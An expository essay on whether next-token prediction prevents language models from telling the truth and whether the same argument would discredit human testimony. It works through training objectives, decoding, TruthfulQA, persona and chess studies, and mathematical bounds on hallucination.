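# Whether being statistical stops a language model from telling the truth, and whether the same argument would condemn human testimony

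## The argument from statistics and the parity objection

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and writes by choosing among them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them for facts. One common argument against believing the answers is that developers train the models to predict text, whether or not it is true, so a language model cannot be truthful. Defenders often reply with the parity objection, which holds that human minds are also statistical, or at least fallible, so the same reasoning would condemn human testimony. Testimony here means people telling one another that something is so, in court or in ordinary life.

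### How a language model comes to write

Developers start with a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a corpus of trillions of words. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a passage from the corpus and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. It repeats this step across the whole corpus.

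The quantity that training raises or lowers is the training objective. In pretraining, the software lowers the average, over all positions in the text, of

−log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the token at position t and P is the probability that the model gave it on the strength of the tokens before it. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1. If the author of the document wrote "Canberra", the penalty is 0.22 (with natural logarithms). If the author wrote "Sydney", the penalty is 2.30, and the parameters move so as to make "Sydney" likelier next time. A good forecast of a false sentence earns exactly what a good forecast of a true one earns.

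A pretrained model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a question may be another question, as on an exam paper. So developers follow pretraining with post-training, in which they give the model sample conversations to imitate and push it towards the kind of answers that human raters prefer. For problems with a checkable result, such as a sum or a piece of code, a program can check the answers and reward those that pass. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), an explanation for general readers, presents next-token prediction as one stage of training.

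The trained model writes text in a loop. It computes probabilities for the next token, a short program called the decoder picks a token, the software adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The decoder can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can always take the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Many chatbots also have a search engine or other tools, whose results become part of the text that the model continues.

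### The argument, premise by premise

In newspapers the argument is short. A column in the Western Standard describes language models as "supercharged autocomplete engines" and infers from their statistical guessing that they have no idea whether a sentence is true or false. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. The objective of that training does not mention truth.
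3. A system trained on an objective that does not mention truth cannot be truthful.
4. So a language model cannot be truthful.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is true of pretraining but leaves out the rest of training. An advocate can extend it by pointing out that human ratings reward what raters like, which may differ from what is true. This works less well when a program checks the answer to a sum, because the reward then depends on correctness. Premise 2 is plainly right about the pretraining formula, which has a term for the token in the text but none for the state of the world. The formula would be the same if the corpus were replaced with the collected writings of flat-earthers.

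The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which is too strong as stated. A clerk might be paid to retype a railway timetable, at a rate that depends on how many characters match the original, with nobody checking her work against the trains. Her copy will still give true departure times wherever the original does, and false ones wherever the original is wrong. The product can therefore have a property that the objective doesn't include. To rescue the inference, the advocate needs the more specific premise that learning to match text leaves no dependable connection between what a language model writes and what is true, and that nothing else in the model's training or use supplies one. That premise is about corpora, networks and training methods, so the objective alone can't establish it.

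### Text as a walk on a graph

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) puts the argument in mathematical form by describing text generation as a random walk on an enormous graph. The points of the graph are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the lines between them carry the probabilities of moving from one token to the next. Starting from the end of the text so far, the model draws the next token, moves to it and draws again, so each answer is one path through the graph. Decoder settings, such as greedy decoding, change how the walk explores the graph, but the paper argues that none of them adds a goal related to truth, so the model generates "not what holds, but what fits." True and false continuations come from the same distribution by the same procedure. On this account, hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that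 a model states as fact, are to be expected, and grounded statements appear only where the probabilities happen to match the facts or where some outside mechanism constrains them.

They also hold that the fault persists when the outputs are accurate, and even when they are calibrated, meaning that the probabilities match how often things turn out true. A lower error rate could not answer their complaint, which is that a plausible answer replaces the work of evaluating one.

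Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about plausible answers but think the picture of a walk on a graph is too coarse. The probability of the next token depends on the whole evolving context, which the network processes through many layers, so there is no fixed probability of moving from one word to another. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do write the full context into their formula, so the criticism applies more to the image than to the equation. But if each point of the graph stands for a whole context, then with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000, the number of points has about 4,700 digits. Almost every walk passes through points that no text in the corpus ever reached, so the network has to compute the probabilities there instead of counting earlier visits. The picture leaves out how it does this. A description this general would also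 fit a witness dictating a statement, since each of her words has some probability given the words before it. Cabitza and Colombo similarly argue that no one could learn from a complete account of a pen's movements whether the legal argument on the page is sound.

A more cautious version of the argument applies only to the bare model, meaning the trained network on its own. Whether asked who lived at 221B Baker Street or who wrote *Middlemarch*, the bare model computes which words are likely to follow such a question in human writing. It performs the same operation even though one answer concerns a fictional detective and the other a real novelist. On this version, the bare model has no beliefs, because having beliefs about the world requires the ability to revise them in light of evidence from the world. A larger system that consults outside sources comes somewhat closer to having that ability.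 The bare model may still contain a great deal of knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, and the argument does not imply that its answers are often wrong.

### Three meanings of "statistical"

Part of the trouble is the word "statistical", which covers several facts about language models that bear on truth in different ways.

Calling a model statistical can mean that its decoder draws words at random, so a user who asks twice may get one true answer and one false one. An engineer can switch this randomness off by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word. The same prompt then yields the same answer every time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. If a model asked for Australia's capital gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.1, it names Sydney about one time in ten when drawing at random and never under greedy decoding. If the two probabilities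 are swapped, greedy decoding always names Sydney. Removing the randomness makes the answers repeatable, but whether they are true still depends on the model's probabilities. A method that uses chance can also be reliable. The Miller–Rabin test, a standard test for prime numbers, tries randomly chosen numbers against the candidate, and the probability that a given composite number passes twenty rounds is below one in a trillion.

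"Statistical" can also mean that whatever the model knows comes from how often words appear in particular contexts. Frequencies can be excellent evidence, as they are in an insurer's mortality table. But the insurer counted deaths, while the model was trained on sentences about deaths, some of which are lies or fiction. The worry in this sense is about how the sentences in a corpus relate to the events they report.

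"Statistical" can also mean that the objective is something other than truth, which is separate from whether a system uses chance or frequencies. A weather service learns from frequencies and issues probabilities, yet its forecasters score themselves against the actual weather. A man who memorises the village gossip word for word draws nothing at random and calculates no frequencies, but nobody has scored him on truth either. When people dismiss a model as "only statistical", they seem to be objecting mainly to its objective. Quattrociocchi and colleagues certainly need this objection, since they extend their complaint to greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling.

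### Four conclusions

"Cannot be truthful" is also imprecise. It may mean that the model's output is never true, is unreliable, is true only by accident, or has no truthful speaker behind it. The example of a loudspeaker at a railway station is enough to distinguish these meanings.

Suppose an automatic announcement gives platform 3 for the 9:14 to Leeds. If the train does leave from platform 3, the announcement is true, and this one case is enough to show that a loudspeaker's output can be true. Reliability is the share of a source's statements, in a stated domain and under stated conditions, that are true, so measuring it takes more than one case. If a worn sensor made the system give the wrong platform one morning in three, the system would be unreliable, although on the other mornings it would be right because of where the train was standing. Now suppose the sensor works but the cable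 fails overnight, so the system replays yesterday's announcements, and the train happens to use platform 3 again. The announcement is true by accident, because the system would have given platform 3 even if the signaller had moved the train. After a proper repair, the system may be right for years because it detects where the train is, but it still isn't honest, since honesty means saying only what one believes and the system has no beliefs.

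Hardly anyone claims that a language model's output is never true. Showing that a model is unreliable requires error rates for specific models on specific questions, which can't be derived from the training objective alone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue partly that the model's probabilities happen to match the facts, and partly that there is no speaker, since the model has no means of forming, holding or revising beliefs. Whether "happen to" is fair depends on whether the model's answers would have been different had the facts been different. The lack of a speaker also troubles philosophers who classify such output as bullshit, or talk indifferent to truth, and this objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. But it is not by itself a reason to expect false answers, since people rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs either.

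### Two forms of the parity objection

The parity objection always has the same form. If some feature of the model were enough to discredit what it says, the same feature would discredit human testimony. But human testimony often deserves belief, so the feature is not enough. Defenders of the objection differ over which feature they have in mind.

Some reply that people are statistical too. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at any level at which an AI predicts tokens, a human predicts sense data. Cabitza and Colombo, writing for a different purpose, observe that people frequently reason from correlations without identifying causes. Critics who distrust models because their knowledge comes from frequencies have to answer this reply, since much ordinary expertise has the same origin, such as a farmer's feeling for the weather or a nurse's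 sense of which patient is about to get worse. The reply is weaker against the objection about the training objective. A critic can grant that brains learn from regularities and still maintain that the farmer ended up with wet hay when he misjudged the weather, while a model in pretraining never receives that kind of correction from the world. Quattrociocchi and colleagues list seven differences of this general kind, from perception to values.

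Others reply that people err too. A University of California news article by Johnson reports that four scholars at its San Diego campus answer the complaint about hallucination by noting that humans are prone to false memories and cognitive biases. They were defending the view that current models have general intelligence, and for that it may be enough that intelligence is compatible with error. But someone deciding whether to believe a statement also needs to know how often the source is wrong on that sort of question, and whether it gives any warning. Pointing out that people err too answers a demand for perfection, but it doesn't establish how the error rates compare. One fallible source may err once in a thousand statements and another once in three.

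Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that similar outputs don't show similar processes. Pigeons can learn to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures are new to them, but this does not show that they reason flexibly about anything else. The essay also describes a test in which models and people judged the reliability of news sources. Their classifications often agreed, but where the evidence was sparse or conflicting, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. That finding bears on testimony because declining to answer is one way a source can limit its errors. The general point about processes is weaker for testimony than for intelligence, since two sources may work quite differently and be right equally often.

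Cabitza and Colombo object that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, colleagues and institutions with a model considered without its retrieval tools, its users or the organisations that deploy it, so part of the contrast comes from the choice of subjects. But they think no plausible account of present systems would support treating the model as a knower like a human being. The same criticism applies to the parity objection if its defender compares one forgetful person with a chatbot that has a search engine.

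So the parity objection also relies on unstated premises. It requires people and models to be alike in the respects that affect reliability, such as what shaped their statements, how often and how badly those statements go wrong, and what catches the errors. It must also assume that human testimony deserves belief, since a sceptic about testimony could accept the likeness and distrust both people and models.

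## How predicting text can favour true statements, and when it favours false ones

The pretraining formula has no term for truth, so if pretraining makes a language model tend to write true statements, that tendency must come from the text or from the way networks learn it. The formula determines how an ideal learner would treat the text.

### The probabilities with the lowest penalty

Suppose that one passage occurs many times in a corpus, with different continuations. Let q(w) be the share of occurrences in which the word w comes next, and let p(w) be the probability that the model gives to w. Each occurrence of w costs the model −log p(w), so the average penalty at this point in the text is

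H(q, p) = −Σ q(w) log p(w)

where the sum runs over the words that occur there. Mathematicians call this quantity the cross-entropy. It splits into two parts:

H(q, p) = −Σ q(w) log q(w) + Σ q(w) log [q(w)/p(w)]

The first part depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The second part is never negative. The proof uses the fact that log x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x = 1. Putting p(w)/q(w) in place of x gives

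Σ q(w) log [p(w)/q(w)] ≤ Σ q(w) [p(w)/q(w) − 1] = Σ p(w) − Σ q(w) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the q's add up to 1 and the p's to at most 1. Reversing the sign shows that the second part of the penalty is at least zero, and it equals zero only when p(w) = q(w) for every word. So the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

If 70% of the continuations give the right answer and the rest give a wrong one, a model that assigns the right answer a probability of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.61. The loss rises to 0.76 at a probability of 0.9, and to 1.39 at 0.99. Training therefore lowers the probability of the right answer if it exceeds that answer's frequency in the training text.

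Truth affects the calculation only through q, which depends on what people wrote and why. People write that Canberra is the capital of Australia because they have been there, or have read a map by somebody who checked. If the government had settled in Melbourne, they would have written "Melbourne", and a model trained on their text would have done the same. On subjects like this, the model's answers depend on the facts through the writers, so it is unfair to say, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues do, that the probabilities merely happen to match the facts. The answers don't depend on the facts in this way when people repeat a belief without checking it. Someone who writes that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck would write it whether or not people who broke mirrors had worse luck.

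A model's reliability on a subject thus depends on how reliable the writers of its training text are on that subject. But a model can also make errors that no writer made, even if its training text contains no mistakes. A claim's influence also depends on how many documents contain it, rather than how many people made it. If two hundred websites reprint one careless press release, the model trains on it two hundred times unless the developers remove the copies.

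### One hundred writers

Suppose the corpus contains 100 people's answers to the same question. Seventy give the right answer, and the other thirty each give a different wrong one. A model that matches the text gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each wrong answer 0.01. If the decoder samples from these probabilities, the model is right 70% of the time, which is worse than the seventy people who answered correctly. If the decoder always picks the most likely answer, the model is right every time.

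Greedy decoding can give the right answer even when most writers are wrong. Suppose that 20 people know the answer and the other 80 guess wrongly, with no more than two of them giving the same wrong answer. The right answer is still the most common one, so greedy decoding gives it. But if 60 writers share one mistake and 40 are right, random drawing gives the right answer 40% of the time and greedy decoding never does. Adding more writers in the same proportions does not change these results.

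These sums treat each answer as a single token. With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss the most common one because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose 100 writers name the capital of Massachusetts. Forty say Boston, and the other 60 are split among New Bedford, New Haven, New York and other places that begin with "New". Boston is the most common answer, but the decoder starts with "New" and cannot change that choice later.

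Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved a general version of the result in *Transcendence* (2024). An ideal model's distribution is the average of its writers' distributions, so when it draws at random, its expected score is the average of their scores and cannot exceed the best writer's. Lowering the temperature, a decoder setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest options, turns the average into something close to a vote among the writers, which can score higher than any one of them.

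Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in records of human games, and capped the rating of the players in each training set. The networks received only the written moves, with no board and no rules. At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, where a weak player might blunder and the vote avoided the blunder.

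The proof assumes that all the writers face the same range of questions and that the questions each one answers are chosen at random. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated, which is the condition that matters most for testimony. In the example, some correlation does no harm as long as no wrong answer gets more votes than the right one. Chess players who blunder in different ways meet this condition fairly well, but people who learned the same myth at school do not.

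### Context and the same question

Since the probability of an answer depends on all the text before it, one can picture the model as estimating what kind of document it is in and then averaging over the possibilities:

P(answer | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(answer | source, context)

Suppose that when documents discuss whether astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, the answer given is yes 99% of the time in encyclopedias and 10% of the time on conspiracy sites. If the preceding text reads like an encyclopedia, with a 98% chance that it is one, the probability of "yes" is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 97%. If the text reads like a conspiracy site, with only a 5% chance that it is an encyclopedia, the probability falls to about 14%. Both numbers are good forecasts of what comes next in such documents. The model has stored the same information in both cases, but it would be a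 reliable source only in the first. A user can lower the probability of a true answer without meaning to, for instance by phrasing a question as a believer in the conspiracy would.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known early test of whether models repeat common human errors. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The test targets what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are likely given the training text. These differ from errors caused by a failure to learn, such as when OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643).

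The three researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The models answered by greedy decoding, and the researchers judged the answers themselves. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They scored separately whether the answer was informative.

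The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the participant's. Changing the prompt markedly affected how often GPT-3 was truthful but barely affected how often it was both true and informative, so the encouraging prompt seems mainly to have replaced falsehoods with evasions.

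Larger models generally did worse. In one family of open models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The derivation above predicts this pattern, since a network that matches the text more closely also matches its superstitions more closely. The open models showed the same trend even though the researchers had not selected the questions against them, which is evidence against the explanation that the questions just happened to trip up GPT-3. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better.

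The gap between 58% and 94% is poor evidence about people and models in general. The human figure comes from one participant who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, while GPT-3 had no search engine. The questions were also meant to expose errors, so they show that imitative falsehoods exist but not how common they are in ordinary use.

The scores are now out of date. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) cite a follow-up in which truthfulness started to rise again beyond a certain model size. They measured a score of 39% for Alpaca, a small model trained to follow instructions, and 74% after further training on part of the question set. Lin and colleagues published the questions, so later training data may well contain the answers. A high score from a recent model is therefore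 weaker evidence of truthfulness than the same score would have been in 2021.

### Writers who tend to be right

The rise from 39% to 74% is surprising because the questions have almost no facts in common. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help answer a question about the climate. Joshi and colleagues explain the rise using what they call personas. Writers who are usually right, such as the BBC or the American public health agency CDC, resemble one another in style and agree on many facts. Writers such as the conspiracy site InfoWars form a different group. A network trained on both kinds of text predicts better if it can identify which kind it is reading, and it can then apply that group's habits to new subjects. On this account, the extra training taught Alpaca few new facts but did teach it which group to imitate.

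Several checks support this reading. Training on false answers lowered truthfulness to 10%. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions did not raise it, so practice at answering questions was not enough. Human judges put the improvement at 32% to 58%, which is smaller than the automatic judge's figure but still large.

But the researchers acknowledge that the set may contain shortcuts, since "no" is often the right answer to a question built on a myth. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, training on truths raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on falsehoods lowered it to 31%. There is therefore better evidence that training on falsehoods in some subjects makes a model less truthful in others than that training on truths makes it more truthful.

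To control what the text contained, Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks on equations by invented writers. Each symbol had two possible readings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose which one counted as true. In one corpus, writers A and B nearly always used the true readings of all four symbols, while writer C nearly always used the false ones. In another, each of the three was right about only two symbols, with little overlap between writers. Four more writers appeared with only three of the symbols, and the researchers tested how the network would complete their equations for the fourth.

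With the first corpus, the network gave the true reading of the fourth symbol for a writer who had been right about three symbols, and the false reading for one who had been wrong about them. With the second corpus, it gave the false reading for the most truthful of the new writers. That writer's record was closest to A's, and A was wrong about the fourth symbol.

The network detected which writers belonged together, not truth itself, because the researchers had chosen at random what counted as true. If the labels "true" and "false" were swapped, the same corpus would show a network learning to follow a group of liars. The groups are less symmetrical in real text, because careful writers on many subjects check the same world and so agree with one another, while people can be wrong in any number of ways. Organised propaganda removes much of the advantage this gives true statements. Even with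 two clear groups, something in the prompt or in later training still has to select the right one.

### A vote with unequal weights

One account of how present-day chatbots come to give true answers combines the vote with this sorting of sources. It holds that a model answering at once usually draws on what people wrote in relevant documents rather than weighing the evidence, and that later training has given more weight to documents that resemble truthful sources. In a simplified version, every document in the corpus has a vote weighted by how closely it fits the question.

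Weighting some text more heavily can lead a model to the right answer even when most writers are wrong. Suppose that in the crowd where 60 writers share a mistake and 40 are right, the 40 write like textbooks, and the model gives that style three times the weight. The right answer then outweighs the mistake by 120 to 60, so random drawing gives it two times in three and greedy decoding gives it every time. If the textbooks contain the mistake, the same weighting makes the model more likely to repeat it. Weighting works when accurate writing tends to share some visible feature, but it fails where nearly everyone is wrong.

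This account can also be used to answer the complaint that a model goes by what sounds plausible instead of evaluating claims. Many people say that Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having read the proof, because they rely on others who have. A model that answers immediately may be relying on its training documents in a similar way. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the written steps are more likely to determine the answer, though sometimes the answer does not follow from them.

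This account of what happens inside a network is largely conjecture. The chess experiment shows that something like a vote can emerge from next-token prediction, but no result here shows that chatbots weigh documents when answering factual questions. The simple version is also incomplete, because models can solve elementary sums that appear in no document, and for those sums there are no stored answers to vote among.

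### Whether true statements are easier to compress

Prediction might also favour truth even when true and false statements are equally common. A model's penalty, calculated with logarithms to base 2, is the number of bits an ideal program would need to store the text using the model, so better prediction means better compression. One rule of arithmetic covers thousands of correct sums, while each random error has to be stored separately. If falsehoods generally take more bits to store, a network of limited size might learn the truths first.

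Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using a corpus of 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved once correctly and once with an error. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right solution half the probability. Researchers usually compare the right answer with a single wrong one, but that comparison is misleading when the errors vary. If there are ten equally likely errors, a model with no preference for the truth gives the right answer 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the right answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced.

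When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 59% of the probability. The figure would have been 78% if the only wrong answer counted were the one in the corpus. Smaller models showed no preference for the right answer on this corpus, but on another corpus models with 12 million parameters or more did. The preference disappeared when all the errors came from one consistent false rule. The model with 86 million parameters then gave the right answer 49%, and the figure stayed close to 50% in models of up to 3 billion. Models also failed to filter out consistent errors in Wikipedia paragraphs where every "France" had been changed to "Japan". When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, models rated the false solution likelier in 72% of pairs, and when it supplied 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs.

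Whether a model favours the right answer seems to depend on whether it can predict the error. In one set of runs, Krestnikov kept the same fixed family of wrong answers and varied how the corpus picked one for each problem. When the pick was random, the right answer held about 55% to 57%. When the model could learn the pick from a digit in the problem, the right answer held 43% to 45%, although it still outweighed the wrong answer that the corpus gave for that problem. Krestnikov leaves open whether the drop means a shift towards the false system or just less confidence in the right answer.

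The results went against the compression idea. If longer falsehoods were at a disadvantage, the right answer's share should be higher against a false rule with 64 stored constants than against a rule with one. Instead, it fell from 56% with one constant to 51% with 64. Krestnikov had claimed compression as the mechanism in an earlier version of the paper, but withdrew the claim in the revision. The 56% is also an awkward exception, since a rule with one constant is a consistent rule too, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why it lost.

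This is one researcher's preprint on small models and artificial mathematics, so its figures are weak evidence about commercial chatbots, but they fit the example of the hundred writers. The nine-point surplus is small compared with the gain from greedy decoding when errors are scattered. The formula alone would produce an even split, so the nine points must come from how the network learned, which nobody has yet explained.

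### Questions said to defeat any statistical respondent

Some critics go further and argue that a model could not answer certain questions even with unlimited training. One version of this argument, from the time of GPT-3, rests on three limits. First, a model can answer only if the right answers form a regularity in language. Second, the user must be able to pick out the intended task by words alone, which is impossible if, say, the question concerns the 2022 Winter Olympics and the training text ends in 2020. Third, the argument goes, neither the training text nor an instruction to answer truthfully can direct the model to the actual world. The word "truth" appears in novels as well as newspapers, and in a detective novel the sentence "the truth is that the butler did it" is correct within the story. The model lowers its penalty by keeping each text consistent with itself.

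Rules of grammar compress well, but birthplaces follow no rule, so the network has to store them one by one. It keeps an imprecise record of them and fills the gaps with plausible details. GPT-3 gave Hull as the birthplace of the British politician John Prescott, who represented the city in Parliament but was born in Prestatyn, Wales.

The first limit is real for facts that nobody wrote down and that don't follow from anything written. But a model that replies "I don't know" when asked about such a fact lacks the knowledge without saying anything false. The second limit applies to a model working without search, since a search engine can put the Olympic results into the prompt for the model to continue from. The storage limit eases with size, because a larger network can keep more birthplaces. It also blurs the birthplaces of fictional characters just as much, so it is a limit on memory more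 than on truth.

The third limit is the serious one, but the argument overstates it. Novels and newspapers differ in vocabulary and layout, among other things, and Joshi and colleagues' equations show that a model can use such differences with nothing but the text. Further training on truthful answers also changed what Alpaca wrote on unrelated questions, which would be hard to explain if nothing in the model distinguished kinds of text. That doesn't settle whether the network separates true from false. Even if words alone never establish which world is the actual one, it doesn't follow that a model will usually pick the wrong one.

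The argument still applies, but only to errors shared by all the sources that look reliable. If every atlas, newspaper and textbook in a corpus had consistently swapped Paris and Tokyo, the model could not detect the swap by comparing sources, and asking it to be truthful would only lead it to repeat the error.

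## Which errors prediction makes unavoidable

Most of the false answers described so far began as false sentences in the corpus. A stronger argument against language models is that a model trained on a corpus with no false sentences will still write some. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a result of this kind for facts that follow no rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". *Nature* published a revised version of the 2025 paper in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). These theorems are the best mathematical support for the argument from statistics.

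### Writing a text and judging one

The proof connects writing with the easier task of judging whether a finished text is valid. It starts with a finite set of plausible texts, such as sentences that give somebody's birthday, of which |V| are valid and |E| are errors. Every text in the corpus is valid, but the model has seen only some of the valid texts and may also give some probability to errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors, which is also how often it writes one when it draws at random.

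Now imagine a test of judgement. Half of the test texts come from the same source as the corpus, and the other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. The model can act as the judge. A text passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise it fails. If m is the share of test texts that this rule gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. When errors far outnumber valid texts and the model is well calibrated, the model writes errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges texts.

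The factor of two arises because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test. Each error is 1/(2|E|) of the test, and if the rule passes it, the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Suppose the rule also fails valid texts that make up 30% of what the source produces, and so 15% of the test. A well-calibrated model then gives about 30% of its probability to texts at or below the threshold. Only a little of this can be on valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them with at most 1/|E| each, so nearly all of it is on errors.

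A stranger's birthday is a good way to check the formula. Suppose the corpus always gives a date when it discusses birthdays, but never mentions this person. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies all 365 as wrong. It therefore misjudges the half of the test texts that give the right date. By the formula, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

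### Where the training objective comes in

The theorem needs only a weak form of calibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Let a be the share of the model's output that falls in T, and let b be the share of the corpus source's output that does. Then δ is the absolute difference between a and b.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. Suppose an engineer multiplies the probability of every text in T by a number s, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average penalty changes by

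log(1 − a + sa) − b log s

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is a − b. If a and b differ, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the penalty, so training has not yet minimized it. This assumes the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is a mild requirement.

Without this step the proof would fail, because it is easy to build a model that makes no errors. It could answer "I don't know" to everything, or repeat documents from an error-free corpus word for word. Both kinds of model predict new text badly, since the first gives no probability to what people usually write and the second gives none to documents it has not seen. A perfect predictor, whose probabilities matched the source exactly, would also make no errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of text. The theorem therefore applies to a model that predicts well from a limited sample. Badly calibrated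 models can also make errors. For example, a model that is certain the stranger was born on 3 March is almost certainly wrong.

Kalai and colleagues state in the preprint that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction, and they note that a human speaker also produces one word at a time. The *Nature* version emphasizes next-word pretraining more, but its main theorem also covers any assignment of probabilities to whole texts. Critics who call a model "autocomplete" are therefore pointing at the wrong feature, because the errors arise when a system learns from a limited sample to match how often people write things, regardless of the order in which it produces the words.

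### Birthdays that the corpus mentions once

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. To work out how often such errors must occur, they define a class of arbitrary facts, in which each question has one right answer chosen at random and independently of the others, so nobody can infer one person's birthday from another's.

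The error rate then depends on how many questions concern people whose birthdays the corpus lacks. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but the Good–Turing estimate, the share of samples in the corpus that occur exactly once, gives a close approximation.

The share of samples that occur exactly once estimates the probability that the next sample will be new. Suppose each sample has a probability q of stating a particular person's birthday. The probability that N samples all miss this person and the next one does not is q(1 − q)^N. On average, the same person adds q(1 − q)^(N−1) to the share of samples that occur exactly once. These two quantities are almost equal for rare facts, and their totals over all people differ by at most 1/N. So if a fifth of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about a fifth of further statements from the same source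 would concern somebody new.

Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, and leave "I don't know" replies out of the count of facts seen once. It is a share of statements, so a corpus that gives Einstein's birthday eight times and two strangers' birthdays once each has a singleton rate of 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. The model may well have memorised the strangers' birthdays, but they matter because they indicate how many other people the corpus missed.

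No learning method helps for those other people. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that the training text contains no information about the missing dates. They can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training, when the model's probabilities are already fixed.

The resulting theorem holds with a probability of at least 99%:

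err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training samples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The 2 comes from the two valid replies to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The long fraction allows for bad luck in the sampling. The preprint and the *Nature* version have the same constants. In the supplement, the allowance is 6 ln(3N/γ)/√N, where γ is the accepted chance of failure. Setting γ to 1% makes the constant term in the numerator 6 ln 300, or 34.2, which the researchers round up to 35.

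With a singleton rate (sr) of 20%, 364 wrong dates (|E|), perfect calibration and 100 million samples (N), the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or 18.0%. With 10,000 samples, the formula subtracts 0.90 for sample size alone, so the result is negative and gives no useful bound. The theorem also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N.

| Training samples | Floor for every calibrated model | Ceiling for the best calibrated model |
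|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 33% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

At this singleton rate, the floor rises above zero at about 330,000 samples. The 20% is an illustration, not a measurement of a real corpus. The rate also holds only if users ask about people in the same proportions as they appear in the corpus, so users who ask mostly about celebrities would see fewer errors.

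Kalai and Vempala's older theorem gives no useful bound for this example. Its simplest form subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 0.82. The bound is useful only where falsehoods outnumber facts by much more, as with statements about who ate which sandwich where, and why.

### Errors outside the theorem

The bound disappears for facts that the corpus repeats. Country capitals appear many times in any large corpus, so their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound also disappears for facts that follow a rule. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about whether 572 is less than 120,523, since the model can learn the rule from other examples.

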